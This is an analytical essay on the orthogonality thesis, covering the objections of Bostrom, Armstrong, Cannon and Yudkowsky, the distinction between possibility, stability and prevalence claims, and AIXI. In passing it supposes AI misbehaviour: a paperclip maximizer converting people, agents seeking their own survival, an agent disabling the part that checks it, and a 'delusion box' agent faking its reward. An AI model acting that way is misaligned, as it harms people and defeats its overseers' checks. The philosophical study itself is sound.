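# Can some goals not exist, not last, or not arise in intelligent agents? Three readings of the limits on orthogonality

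## The orthogonality thesis and its stated exceptions

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. If this is right, we cannot infer from a machine's high intelligence that it will be kind, wise, or interested in anything humans would think worth doing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in a 2012 article, and restated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Writers who argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity often rely on it, and critics of that argument often attack it.

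Much of the criticism is that an intelligent agent cannot have certain goals. Bostrom had already granted that there are such cases, and he lists some directly before he states the thesis. They are a good place to begin because "cannot" means different things from one case to the next.

### Intelligence, goals and paperclips

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition leaves out the worth of an agent's goals, whereas in everyday speech "intelligent" is partly a compliment, and people half expect a very intelligent person to have sensible aims. John Danaher explains the choice in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, using the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world.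 Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational or in some way mentally deficient, but economists generally do not, as long as he ranks his wants consistently and acts on them. Bostrom is closer to the economists, but he also requires skill, so the grass-counter is intelligent if he is good at getting what he wants. Danaher adds that this skill must presumably include forming reasonably true beliefs about the world, since an agent needs those to manipulate it reliably.

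An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. The philosopher Leonard Dung's article *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives money as an example of an instrumental goal, since people want it for what it can buy. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Instrumental goals do depend on intelligence, because a more intelligent agent finds better means. Bostrom also thinks that agents with very different final goals would often want the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

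It is less obvious when a machine has a goal. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, uses an informal test in *General Purpose Intelligence*, the longest early defence of the thesis. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

The stock illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximizer, a highly intelligent agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. In the usual version, the machine turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people. It doesn't hate people and it isn't malfunctioning, but they are made of usable matter and their survival doesn't serve its final goal. Bostrom's 2012 article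 gives two similar examples, an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi forever. The goals are deliberately pointless, because if an agent could be superb at planning and still care only about sand, then high intelligence does not bring good aims with it.

### A graph of possible agents

Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Each point represents a logically possible agent with that level of intelligence and that final goal. As Danaher points out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), Bostrom needs "orthogonal" to mean that the two properties can vary independently. The word's geometric meaning, "at right angles", is not relevant here.

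The graph of intelligence against goals is useful, but one should not rely on it too heavily. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what the goal axis would measure. Levels of intelligence run from low to high, but goals have no natural order. Counting sand does not rank above or below calculating pi, so no line on the graph could show intelligence and goals rising together.

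According to the orthogonality thesis, for nearly every combination of an intelligence level and a final goal, an agent with both could exist. To refute it, a critic would need to find many combinations that no agent could have, because the words "more or less" in the thesis already allow for some exceptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still allow for exceptions in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where their page on *Orthogonality* is headed "AIs Can Have (Almost) Any Goal".

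Whether such agents are possible is a separate question from how many there would be and how hard one would be to build. Bostrom warns in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without it being easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent that goal. But he does not always keep possibility and difficulty apart. Earlier in the article, he remarks that an AI with a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may well be true, but it is a guess about engineering, and a graph of possible agents cannot support it.

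### What Bostrom excepts

According to the 2012 article, the points on the graph are all possible agents apart from "some weak constraints", and Bostrom gives three.

Bostrom's first constraint is that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to store very complex motivations. His second is that an agent's motivations may need to be "functionally integrated" with the processes by which it decides. He does not elaborate, but suppose someone writes a list of noble aims to a disk and nothing on that disk ever affects what the machine does. Those aims are not the machine's. Connecting a complex set of motivations to every decision takes processing power, and perhaps some intelligence too.

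Both limits concern what an agent can be at a given moment, and they apply mostly to agents of low intelligence. Danaher noted this about the first limit in 2012, and added that Bostrom had no reason to worry about it because his concern was superintelligence. More memory and computing power reduce the difficulty but do not entirely remove it. In Armstrong's examples, a goal might take five planets' worth of material to describe, or an agent might need twenty years each time it checked its goal. No agent with such a goal could function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. Danaher also wondered whether, if some goals are out of reach for agents of low intelligence, others might be out of reach for very intelligent ones, a question that Bostrom's list does not answer.

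Third, minds that can modify themselves may face what Bostrom calls "dynamical constraints". His example is an intelligent mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid", which might not stay intelligent for long.

Suppose that on Monday this mind is highly intelligent and its final goal is to be stupid. That combination is possible, so it is a point on the graph. The mind then rewrites its own code, and its intelligence helps it succeed, so by Friday it is stupid. The combination existed but did not last, because the agent was good at getting what it wanted. The agent lost its intelligence, but its goal may have stayed the same all week. The example therefore does not show an intelligent agent giving up a goal, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that a sufficiently intelligent machine would outgrow the goal of making paperclips.

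Armstrong discusses the same agent and is blunter than Bostrom, writing that the thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is the wish to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of oneself. (A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true statement that a given formal system cannot prove.) Armstrong calls motivations like this mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. He writes that the agent that wants to be less efficient could start out at any level of intelligence but would not stay there long, and that it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place.

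The last remark is not in Bostrom's passage. An agent that wanted to be stupid would be unlikely to study, practise, or improve its own design. If agents could become highly intelligent only through such efforts, no highly intelligent agent with this goal would arise. But someone could still build one that was highly intelligent from the start.

Armstrong then drops these goals from the discussion. He defends the thesis that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. He does not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", and treats the thesis as a claim about possible states. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open what happens to an agent once it starts to learn or to rewrite itself.

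Even careful readers blur the distinction between goals that cannot last in an intelligent agent and goals that cannot exist in one. In 2012 Danaher described the mind that wants to be stupid as one that would not sustain a high level of intelligence for long. Two years later, Philosophical Disquisitions summarised the book and described such a goal as "not consistent with a high level of intelligence", which implies that an agent with that goal could not be highly intelligent even briefly.

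### Cannon's complaint

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, argues that Bostrom understates the constraints. He objects to Bostrom's word "weak" because, for any given agent, innumerable purposes are too complex for it to have. He also wants to widen the dynamical constraint, since an agent can undermine itself by changing its surroundings as easily as by changing its own mind, and innumerable purposes would lead it to do so, directly or indirectly.

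In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dropped the word "weak" from this passage, wrote only that "some qualifications could be added", and merged the memory requirement into the point about integration. He still insisted that the qualifications must not obscure the independence of intelligence and motivation. Cannon replied in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) that, strictly speaking, the qualifications seem to "defeat the basic point". He argued that large regions of the space of goals are incompatible with large regions of the space of intelligence, and that a thesis with so many exceptions is no longer the orthogonality thesis.

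Cannon has a point about the phrase "more or less any", which is vague and has to cover a great deal if every level of intelligence counts, down to the lowest. But infinitely many pairs could be excluded and infinitely many still remain, so "innumerable" settles little, and it matters more which pairs are excluded. The limits of capacity that Cannon cites rule out simple agents with complex goals. They don't rule out a superintelligence with a simple goal, which is the case that made the thesis famous. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said in a comment on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* that he took Bostrom's "more or less any level of intelligence" as meant only to leave out the low levels. On that reading, Cannon's first objection is correct but does little to weaken the thesis.

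His other objection concerns whether some combinations of goal and intelligence can last. He writes that "technically" some goals cannot be combined with some levels of intelligence, and that "practically" some cannot persist when combined with them. He counts both claims against the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations are possible. A mind bent on annihilating its environment has to exist, and be intelligent, for some time before it succeeds, so that combination is possible even if it doesn't last.

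*The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2015) proposes a replacement for the orthogonality thesis. A simple intelligence can have only simple goals, while a complex one can have simple or complex goals, so the range of possible goals widens as intelligence grows. Cannon adds that a mind's structure may also rule out some simpler goals. Humans, for example, are more intelligent than butterflies but may still be incapable of some of the goals a butterfly has. That may be true of human minds, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some design of mind could have the goal. Despite his criticism, Cannon still accepts the thesis's practical lesson that people are too quick to assume a superintelligence would want what they want, and he considers that assumption dangerous.

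### A weaker and a stronger thesis

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates two versions of the thesis that Bostrom's wording does not distinguish. The weak form says that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, at least one possible agent design pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal is no harder for it than the goal itself makes it. If aliens paid human beings a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and according to the strong form an agent that simply wants paperclips could be at least as good at it. The claim excludes goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form also partly concerns whether an agent can keep its goal over time. If an agent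 that wanted paperclips found it peculiarly hard to make sure that it went on wanting them, while one that wanted to be nice to all sapient life could easily preserve its goal, Yudkowsky would count that as evidence against the strong form. It is less clear how much inefficiency the strong form allows. In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximizer 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources would be good enough, whereas Christiano had assumed that the gap must shrink towards nothing as the agents become more sophisticated.

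### What "cannot" might mean

Newer objections are no clearer than older ones about whether some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or only unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip story as "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In living things, the argument goes, the two developed together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to doubt that evolution would produce a paperclip maximizer. But the same paper describes the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what an intelligent agent could pursue "in theory", and an unlikely agent may still be possible. Dung points out that the thesis as Bostrom states it would stand even if a superintelligence would very likely have moral goals. He grants that such a finding would go against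 the spirit of the thesis and undermine the case for existential risk.

Supporters of the thesis make the opposite mistake, treating a proof that bad goals are possible as evidence that we should expect them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a small poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and final goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility. Both samples are tiny, and one commenter suspected that people had read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". Still, the large difference in answers between the two wordings suggests that many people who use the thesis have not decided which claim they are making.

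Someone who objects that no intelligent agent could have a certain goal may mean that such an agent cannot exist, that it could exist but not for long, or that it could exist and last but is unlikely ever to arise.

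## Three claims about restricted goals and how they relate

People state all three objections in similar words, such as "nothing that smart would care about paperclips". Supporters of the orthogonality thesis are no more careful. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) found the thesis true but useless on one reading and useful but implausible on another, and suspected that supporters might not notice when they switch between the two. He tested the thesis on a list of imaginary agents, including one that wants as much phlogiston as possible (a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off), and noticed his own thinking becoming imprecise.

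A little notation makes the switch easier to catch.

### The definitions

Let G(x) be the final goal of an agent x, and I(x) its level of intelligence. Choose a goal g, say making paperclips, and a level c, say that of a very good human scientist. The possibility claim about g and c is:

There is no agent x with G(x) = g and I(x) ≥ c.

The condition is "at least c" rather than "exactly c" because, as Armstrong notes, one can always make an agent stupider or less efficient. The interesting question is therefore whether highly intelligent agents can have the goal. If the claim is true at one level, it is also true at every higher level.

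Under the stability claim, agents with g and at least c exist, but most of them lose g. The claim also depends on a revision process R, by which agents change from one step to the next, and a number of steps n.

P(x loses g at some point in the first n steps of R | G(x) = g and I(x) ≥ c at the start) > 1/2

The vertical bar means "given that". R might be learning from experience, an agent rewriting its own code, or a company retraining its model every year. An agent that drops g and later picks it up again still counts as having lost it. Anyone making the claim should also specify which agents "most" refers to, since a process might remove the goal from simple agents but not from complex ones.

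The prevalence claim concerns a production process Q, which is whatever brings agents into existence or decides which ones remain:

P(G(x) = g | I(x) ≥ c, and x comes from Q) ≤ ε

Here ε is some small number, which people seldom state.

Other writers have mostly divided the subject in two. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the words "could in principle" ambiguous. They might mean only that an agent exists mathematically, which would still allow some combinations of goals and intelligence to be far more natural and likely than others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from 2026, separates "logical" from "empirical" orthogonality, but its empirical half covers both what self-modification does to a goal and which agents win a competition. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function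 in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong thesis, on which a goal and a level of intelligence are compatible in any environment, from a weak one, on which they are compatible in some environment. They count it against the strong thesis if an agent changes its own goal, which bears on stability as defined above.

### Naming the process

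The stability claim has no content without R, and neither does the prevalence claim without Q. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, gives the example of a species that strives for its own extinction. Such a species is possible, but natural selection is unlikely to produce one. A laboratory that set out to program such creatures might produce thousands. "Agents that want to go extinct are rare" is true of natural selection and false of the laboratory, so it is neither true nor false until someone specifies the process.

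Bostrom considers two production processes that could help us predict a superintelligence's goals. If its designers are competent enough to give it a goal that it stably pursues, then anyone who knows what the designers want can predict what it will do. If someone makes the machine by copying a human brain in detail, it might inherit that person's motives. Each process would make a few goals common and the rest rare, but the orthogonality thesis could still be true. Bostrom warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt the inherited goals. So even this simple prediction depends on the production process supplying the goal and later revision not changing it.

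People often leave Q out. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* cites a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He asks why we should expect to hit the target without some specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space of goals. In asking this, he treats building an AI as a random draw from all possible goals. Nobody builds AI that way, and "at random" does not specify one procedure, because goals have no natural order or unit of size. Miles is right that we need a reason to expect a hit, but we also need a reason to expect any particular kind of miss, and both reasons have to come from the method developers actually use. The same essay describes a process that would favour safe goals. If human-compatible motives turn out to be about as easy to build as any others, most AIs will have them because most developers want them to.

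### Grades of possibility

The possibility claim doesn't need a process, but "no agent" is still unclear, because something can be impossible in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. No one can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. A reader can accept a sentence in one sense and reject it in another. In the entry's example, Caesar says he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked, and Cleopatra says he couldn't have, since he had promised to meet her there.

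Philosophers often define one kind of necessity in terms of another by narrowing the range of worlds they consider. Some logically possible worlds obey our laws of nature, and whatever happens in none of them is physically impossible. In some of those worlds, human beings have only the materials and methods within their reach, and we cannot build an agent that exists in none of these. An agent we can build is therefore physically possible, and a physically possible agent is logically possible, but the reverse does not hold in either case.

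Bostrom's graph is about logically possible agents. Armstrong considers all three grades. He starts with theoretical agents that have impossibly large resources, then asks whether efficient agents with the same goals could exist in our universe, and then whether people could build them. He admits that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He defends a weaker claim about these agents, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that this wording most naturally suggests that a highly intelligent agent is almost as likely to have one set of motives as another. That would be a prevalence claim that doesn't specify the process producing the agents. Armstrong probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

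Confidence in the orthogonality thesis can depend heavily on which grade of it is meant. When Yudkowsky put his own confidence at 99%, Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search running on unlimited computing power, or whether it had to be efficient. He argued that if "can exist" means physically possible, only the second reading makes sense, because any physical system probably has limited resources. On that reading he called 99% "clearly crazy". Even if the agent had to be only half as efficient as its rivals, he would go no further than "very likely". Because his doubts were about efficient physical agents, an abstract formula with unlimited computing power would not remove them.

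### How many goals

Objections also differ in how many goals they rule out. Armstrong names two positions a critic might take on the superintelligences humans could design. Incompleteness is the view that there are "large categories of goals" that none of them could have. Convergence is the view that all of them would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the current range of human motives. Convergence implies Incompleteness, since almost every goal lies outside a small set. Incompleteness does not imply Convergence, because if half of all describable goals were impossible for superintelligences to have, designers could still choose from the other half.

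In an online draft, Armstrong had defined Incompleteness as the view that there are "some goals" that no superintelligence of ours could have. The published wording is better because a single odd goal would make the draft's version true, and the orthogonality thesis already allows for odd goals. Armstrong adds that Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, although people are often really arguing about Convergence.

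Armstrong thinks Convergence is very unlikely because it requires so much to go wrong. It requires that, for the vast majority of goals, a superintelligence with the goal could exist and someone with that goal could build a superintelligence, yet every attempt to build one that shares the goal would fail, even if the builder knew about the danger and did everything possible to prevent it. It also requires that an agent that made itself more intelligent step by step could not keep its goal. This last condition is about stability, so Convergence is not purely a claim about which agents we could build. Armstrong also asks why the failures should all produce the same goals, since accidents and bugs might just as well scatter the results over a wider range. One cannot conclude from "superintelligent AIs won't have the goals we want them to have" that they will all have the same few goals.

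This is a good argument against Convergence but, as Armstrong says, a weaker one against Incompleteness, because it is more plausible that some types of goal are out of reach than that nearly all of them are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the rest of his paper focuses on Convergence, which is the stronger claim and easier to refute. The essay argues that even if he refutes it, the goals of the superintelligences people actually build might still cluster strongly, as human motives do, because goals can cluster even when all of them are within reach.

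The number of goals matters for the other two claims as well. Taylor defines and rejects a Diagonality Thesis, inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, which holds that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. It resembles Armstrong's Convergence, but "tend" could mean either that each agent's goal changes as it becomes more intelligent or that the more intelligent agents in a population have more similar goals. For prevalence, Yudkowsky describes a view he calls "pragmatic inevitability", which holds that almost all the development methods open to humans produce agents that behave as if they were pursuing the same goal. Unlike Convergence, this view allows a few methods to produce agents that behave as if they had a different goal.

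A prevalence claim about one narrow goal is usually true but not very interesting. Suppose a process gives the paperclip goal to one agent in a million, whatever their intelligence. The goal is then rare among highly intelligent agents, but it is just as rare among less intelligent ones, so intelligence doesn't explain the rarity. To show that intelligence discourages a goal, a critic has to compare highly intelligent agents with less intelligent ones from the same process. The rarity of paperclip maximizers is also little comfort if the other 999,999 agents have equally strange goals. A prevalence claim is worth arguing about when it covers a large category, such as all goals that leave no room for human beings.

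### What follows from what

If an agent with goal g and intelligence of at least c cannot exist, then no process can produce one, and no agent can hold g at that level for even one step. The probability in the prevalence claim is therefore zero for every Q that yields agents of that intelligence. The stability claim is strictly false in this case, because it assumes that such agents exist, but this doesn't matter to a critic who has proved the possibility claim. How widely these results apply depends on the kind of impossibility. If the agent is physically impossible, no process anywhere will produce it, but if humans merely cannot build it, evolution or another civilisation still might.

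Armstrong uses this entailment to show how much a critic has to defend. If no efficient algorithm in the real world could have a certain goal, then a human society with a strong motive, a million years and huge resources would fail to design one that did. No pattern of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, would train one, and no evolutionary pressure would lead to one. Armstrong even counts a whole society as an algorithm, so a society that badly wanted to achieve the goal would have to be incapable of doing so. He finds all of this extraordinarily hard to believe. Critics who argue that evolution would never produce a paperclip maximizer, or that current training would not, are defending only one of these consequences. They may well be right about it, but that would not show that no such agent could exist.

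One example of an agent that keeps its goal does not settle the stability claim either. Danaher notes on Philosophical Disquisitions that Bostrom seems to suppose that a superintelligent AI "could be" programmed with overwhelming and dynamically stable final goals, and he considers that wording significant. If one such agent is possible, the claim that no agent could keep its goal is false. But the stability claim is about most agents, so it can be true even if there are many exceptions. Armstrong, who left stability out of his defence, remarked that free variation over time could be quite hard to define. A definition would need to specify a revision process, a number of steps and a starting population.

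How hard an agent is to build can affect how common such agents are. Taylor reads Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality as the claim that an agent's code need be only about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. If a process wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, every extra bit would halve a program's probability. An agent that needed twenty more bits than strong orthogonality allows, just to keep its goal and its reasoning working together, would be about a million times less likely to appear. A failure of strong orthogonality could therefore make a goal extremely rare without making it impossible. AI companies don't write programs at random, so the size of the penalty under their methods would need a separate estimate.

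### A two-state example

It is tempting to think that a goal which agents tend to lose must be rare, and that a goal which they never lose must be common. Neither follows. Take a large population of agents whose intelligence stays above c throughout, and look only at whether each one has g. At every step, an agent with g loses it with probability a, and an agent without g acquires it with probability b. If p is the share of agents that have g now, the share at the next step is:

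p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The share stops changing when as many agents lose g as acquire it. That happens when pa = (1 − p)b, which gives p = b/(a + b).

Suppose a is 1% and b is 9%. At equilibrium, 90% of the agents have g (0.09/0.10). But an agent that starts with g has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of keeping it without a break for 100 steps. About 53% of the agents that start with g lose it at least once but have it again at step 100. So with n set at 100, the stability claim is true of g even though 90% of the agents have g at any given moment.

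If both probabilities are zero and one agent in a million starts with g, the goal is perfectly stable, because no agent ever loses it. No agent acquires it either, so the share of agents with g stays at one in a million. That share depends entirely on the process that assigned the goals at the start.

How long an agent keeps a goal depends only on a, while the share at equilibrium depends on the ratio of a to b. With a at 1%, the share can be anything from zero to about 99%, depending on b. We can infer almost nothing about how long agents keep the goal from an equilibrium share of 90%. If a were 0.01% and b were 0.09%, the share would still be 90%, but 99% of initial holders would keep g for 100 steps without a break.

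Anyone who argues that a goal will be rare because reflection undermines it is assuming that b is low, meaning that agents rarely regain the goal after losing it. Someone who expects paperclip maximizers because agents protect their goals is assuming that some agents acquire that goal in the first place. Stability does make a goal common if agents can acquire it, even slowly. If agents never lose g and each agent without it has a 0.1% chance per step of acquiring it, then in a population that starts without g, 63% of agents have it after 1,000 steps, and eventually all of them do.

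In real populations, agents differ, the probabilities change, and some agents copy themselves while others disappear. Copying can spread a goal even if no agent ever changes its goals. If agents with goal g multiply 10% faster per step than everyone else, they grow from one in a million to half the population in about 145 steps.

### Evidence for each claim

A critic who makes a possibility claim, that no intelligent agent could have a certain goal, has to rule that goal out for every possible design, and one working design is enough to refute the claim. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with some kinds of agent being unable to have certain goals. Yudkowsky describes one such agent, AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent. It can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to rework to care about making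 huge diamonds in the outside world, though another design might be able to.

The example must also show the right kind of possibility. A formula for an agent with unlimited computing power shows that a combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but not that it could exist in our universe. Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If descriptions of minds are a million bits long, there are 2^1,000,000 of them, and each is another chance for some mind to have the goal. He concedes that the argument is very generic, and that a sceptic could apply it equally well to minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. It is a reason to be wary of claims that no mind could have a given goal, but it falls far short of proving that one could.

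Useful evidence for a stability claim comes from analysing what the revision process does to a goal, or from following the same agents over time. Surveys of the whole population are not enough. In the example with 90% at equilibrium, repeated surveys would show the same share at every step, but would not reveal that most of the original holders had lost the goal at some point.

To measure prevalence, one would ideally take many sufficiently intelligent agents from the named process and count how many have goal g, assuming one could tell. Suppose a company trained a thousand such agents and found none with g. If the true rate were three in a thousand, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. The count would therefore be good evidence that g is rare under this kind of training, but hardly any evidence that g is impossible. It would be a weaker guide if the company changed its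 training methods. If no sufficiently intelligent agents exist yet, people have to extrapolate from less intelligent ones or reason about how the process works, and both are less reliable than counting.

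## Which goals cannot be combined with high intelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligent paperclip maximizer to refute the claim that high intelligence rules out such goals, so defenders of the orthogonality thesis describe designs instead. Some designs are rough verbal sketches, and others are equations precise enough to prove theorems about.

### Paperclips without the payment

Yudkowsky starts from human planners whom aliens pay for every paperclip. His argument has four premises:

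- How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, and a skilled planner can estimate the answer.
- A skilled planner can also search for plans that would produce a great many.
- Neither the estimate nor the search depends on why the planner wants paperclips.
- A machine could carry out the plans it finds without anyone paying it.

If all four are true, an agent could pursue paperclips for their own sake and plan just as well as the people who pursued them for money.

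The premises about estimating and searching are the safest, since any manufacturer does both. Paid planners would also keep eating, and they would fund physics research if better physics meant more paperclips. If a critic can see that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, a machine that plans equally well can see it too. This answers the objection that a machine with no curiosity would study nothing but paperclips and fall behind.

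Yudkowsky supports the premise that motives make no difference with the philosopher David Hume's observation that facts alone never seem to tell us what we ought to do. We can look outside to see whether it is sunny, but to conclude that we ought to go out we also need a premise such as "it is good to get some sun". Similarly, a planner can work out how many paperclips a plan would produce without any view on whether paperclips are worth having. The premise would fail if a machine could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only by failing to see how pointless they are, because the paid planners can see this and still do their work. Whether moral knowledge could stop a machine from wanting paperclips is a separate dispute.

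In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, Geraschenko doubted the last step, writing that the argument seemed to be about how hard goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. The argument does have a gap here, because the paid planners' final goal is wealth and paperclips are only a means to it.

Armstrong suggested a way to close it in his 2012 draft. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun does not make them less intelligent. Armstrong would build a similar threat into a single program with two parts. One part is capable and wants above all to survive. The other is crude, measures progress towards some goal, and erases the capable part if there is no progress. Judged by its behaviour, the whole program pursues whatever the crude part measures. This is fairly convincing for a machine of human ability, but a much more intelligent one might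 find a way to disable the crude part.

For higher levels of intelligence, Armstrong turns to Oracles, hypothetical superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions. A human-level AI with the paperclip goal could list possible actions, ask the Oracle what each would lead to, and choose the best. It might also ask which action would produce the most paperclips, since that is a factual question. Anyone who thinks superintelligent agents can't have this goal must therefore explain why such an Oracle is impossible, or why the AI and the Oracle would fail together although each works on its own.

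### AIXI and the reward channel

The most exact design is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter presents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as an optimal agent for an unknown environment. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, that hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2^−K. AIXI updates these weights as observations come in and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although other agents may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, but Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, a computable version that limits time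 and program length.

AIXI's formula is the same whatever the reward is for. Armstrong's draft concluded that AIXI works for any utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore trivially true of theoretical agents. Yudkowsky replied that this was false. AIXI can maximize its reward signal, or some other function of its sensory data, but not the number of paperclips in the world. This is hard to fix because AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict observations, and two programs can make the same predictions while describing the world differently. One might track atoms and another fields, and neither has to contain anything labelled "paperclip" that a utility function could count.

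Armstrong accepted the correction. In the published version, he wrote instead that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and in a footnote he set aside the difficulties of measuring it. But if AIXI is connected to a machine that counts paperclips, AIXI's final goal is a high reading on the counter. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts Ring and Orseau's argument about a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. With the box, the agent would receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the agent would average some lower reward r. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, its expected reward is at least P if it tries to use the box and at most rP + (1 − P) if it doesn't. When r is 0.9, trying to use the box is the better choice once P exceeds about 91%, and the agent can raise P by exploring.

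AIXI is still a counterexample to the claim that every highly intelligent mind must value sapient life, because its formula accepts any reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the reward with a rule that scores whole histories of the agent's actions and observations. They proved that an optimal policy exists for every such rule that is continuous, which means roughly that a long enough opening stretch of a history fixes its score as closely as one likes.

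They also give a reward rule for which no policy is optimal. The agent scores only once, when it first takes a certain action, and taking it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. This is an exception, but a mild one, because an agent that acts at step 1,000 still earns 0.999.

Even Wyeth and Hutter's agent has goals only about its own actions and observations. To give an agent goals about the world outside, Hibbard proposes that it first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the objects in the model. He compares this to judging that his dogs are reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen, though he can't see or hear them. Designers would have to describe the relevant objects in advance so that the agent could find them in its model. If nothing matched the description,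 the agent would fail or keep searching, and in a completely unknown environment the method is impossible. Paperclips are an easier case, because designers know a good deal about them and their environment. The case for agents with goals about the outside world therefore rests on a plausible design, which Hibbard demonstrates with two simple examples but does not prove in general.

### From impossible machines to real ones

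Armstrong uses a thought experiment to extend the argument from agents like AIXI to agents that could exist in our universe. In it, a super-agent with unlimited resources has some goal G and tries to design an efficient real-world agent with the same goal. If it succeeds, the real-world agent is possible, even though the super-agent that designed it could not exist.

The thought experiment doesn't prove that the super-agent would succeed, since it would fail if no efficient agent could have G. The experiment is more useful as an addition to Armstrong's list of what someone who denies orthogonality must accept. That list includes the failure of a human society that spends a million years trying to design such an agent.

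Armstrong gives even people who would find goal G repugnant a motive to design an algorithm that has it. A powerful and truthful being promises them great benefits if they succeed and destruction if they fail. It also promises that nobody will ever use the algorithm, which removes the moral objection to designing it. It is very hard to believe that people in this position could not design a machine that makes paperclips, but easy to believe that they would fail with some other goals.

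### The exceptions

Some goals are contradictory, such as having a number of apples that is both even and odd. An agent can arguably still aim for such a goal, even though it cannot achieve it. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to disprove, within classical logic, the rule that A and "if A then B" together imply B. It would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

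Circular preferences are more troublesome. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. Defenders of the thesis told Geraschenko that such preferences don't count as goals. He was not satisfied, because the thesis becomes a tautology if "goals" means only the goals that intelligent agents can have. Yudkowsky replied that the arguments that depend on the thesis still work if we consider only agents without circular preferences, which can include both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer.

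Other goals are consistent but intractable. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making the SHA-512 value of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of 512 bits, and any change to the data changes the string unpredictably. A superintelligence with this goal would have no idea what to do, and neither would humans if aliens paid them to pursue it.

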